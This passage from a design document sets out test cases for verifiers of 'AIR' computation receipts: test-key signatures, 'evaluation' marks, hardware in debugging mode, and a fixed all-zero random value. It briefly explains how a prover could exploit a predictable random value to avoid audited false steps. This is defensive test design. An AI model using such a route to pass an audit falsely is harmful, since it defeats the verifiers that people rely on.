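The private key for AIR's test vectors is public so that anyone can sign faulty receipts for testing. If an operator left the matching public key in a production verifier's list of trusted keys, anyone could sign a receipt for any amount of work and the verifier would accept it. The set therefore needs a flawless receipt signed with the test key. The verifier should accept that receipt in its test configuration and reject it in production.

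The receipt with the test key should be marked "production". AIR receipts can also be marked "evaluation", and a production verifier must refuse those. A receipt with both the test key and the evaluation mark would therefore fail even if the verifier lacked one of the two checks. A second case should have the evaluation mark and a genuine key. Tsyrulnikov warns that the "production" mark proves nothing by itself, because the software writes it and could write it falsely. The mark only helps software that labels its receipts truthfully to keep test receipts out of live use.

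Hardware can also be in a test mode. Tsyrulnikov requires a verifier that vouches for production security to reject a protected environment in debugging mode, even if its attestation is genuine and its measurements match. The challenge set should therefore include another case with a production key and a production mark but an attestation that reports debugging mode.

Test randomness carries a similar risk. For one of their cost calculations, Xia and colleagues replaced the public random value with a fixed string of zeros, which makes the calculation repeatable. But if a live verifier used the same string, a prover could work out, before sealing the records, which steps the verifier would check, and adjust the records until the draw avoided every false step. The challenge set should include an attempt to start an audit with that value, which a production verifier should refuse.
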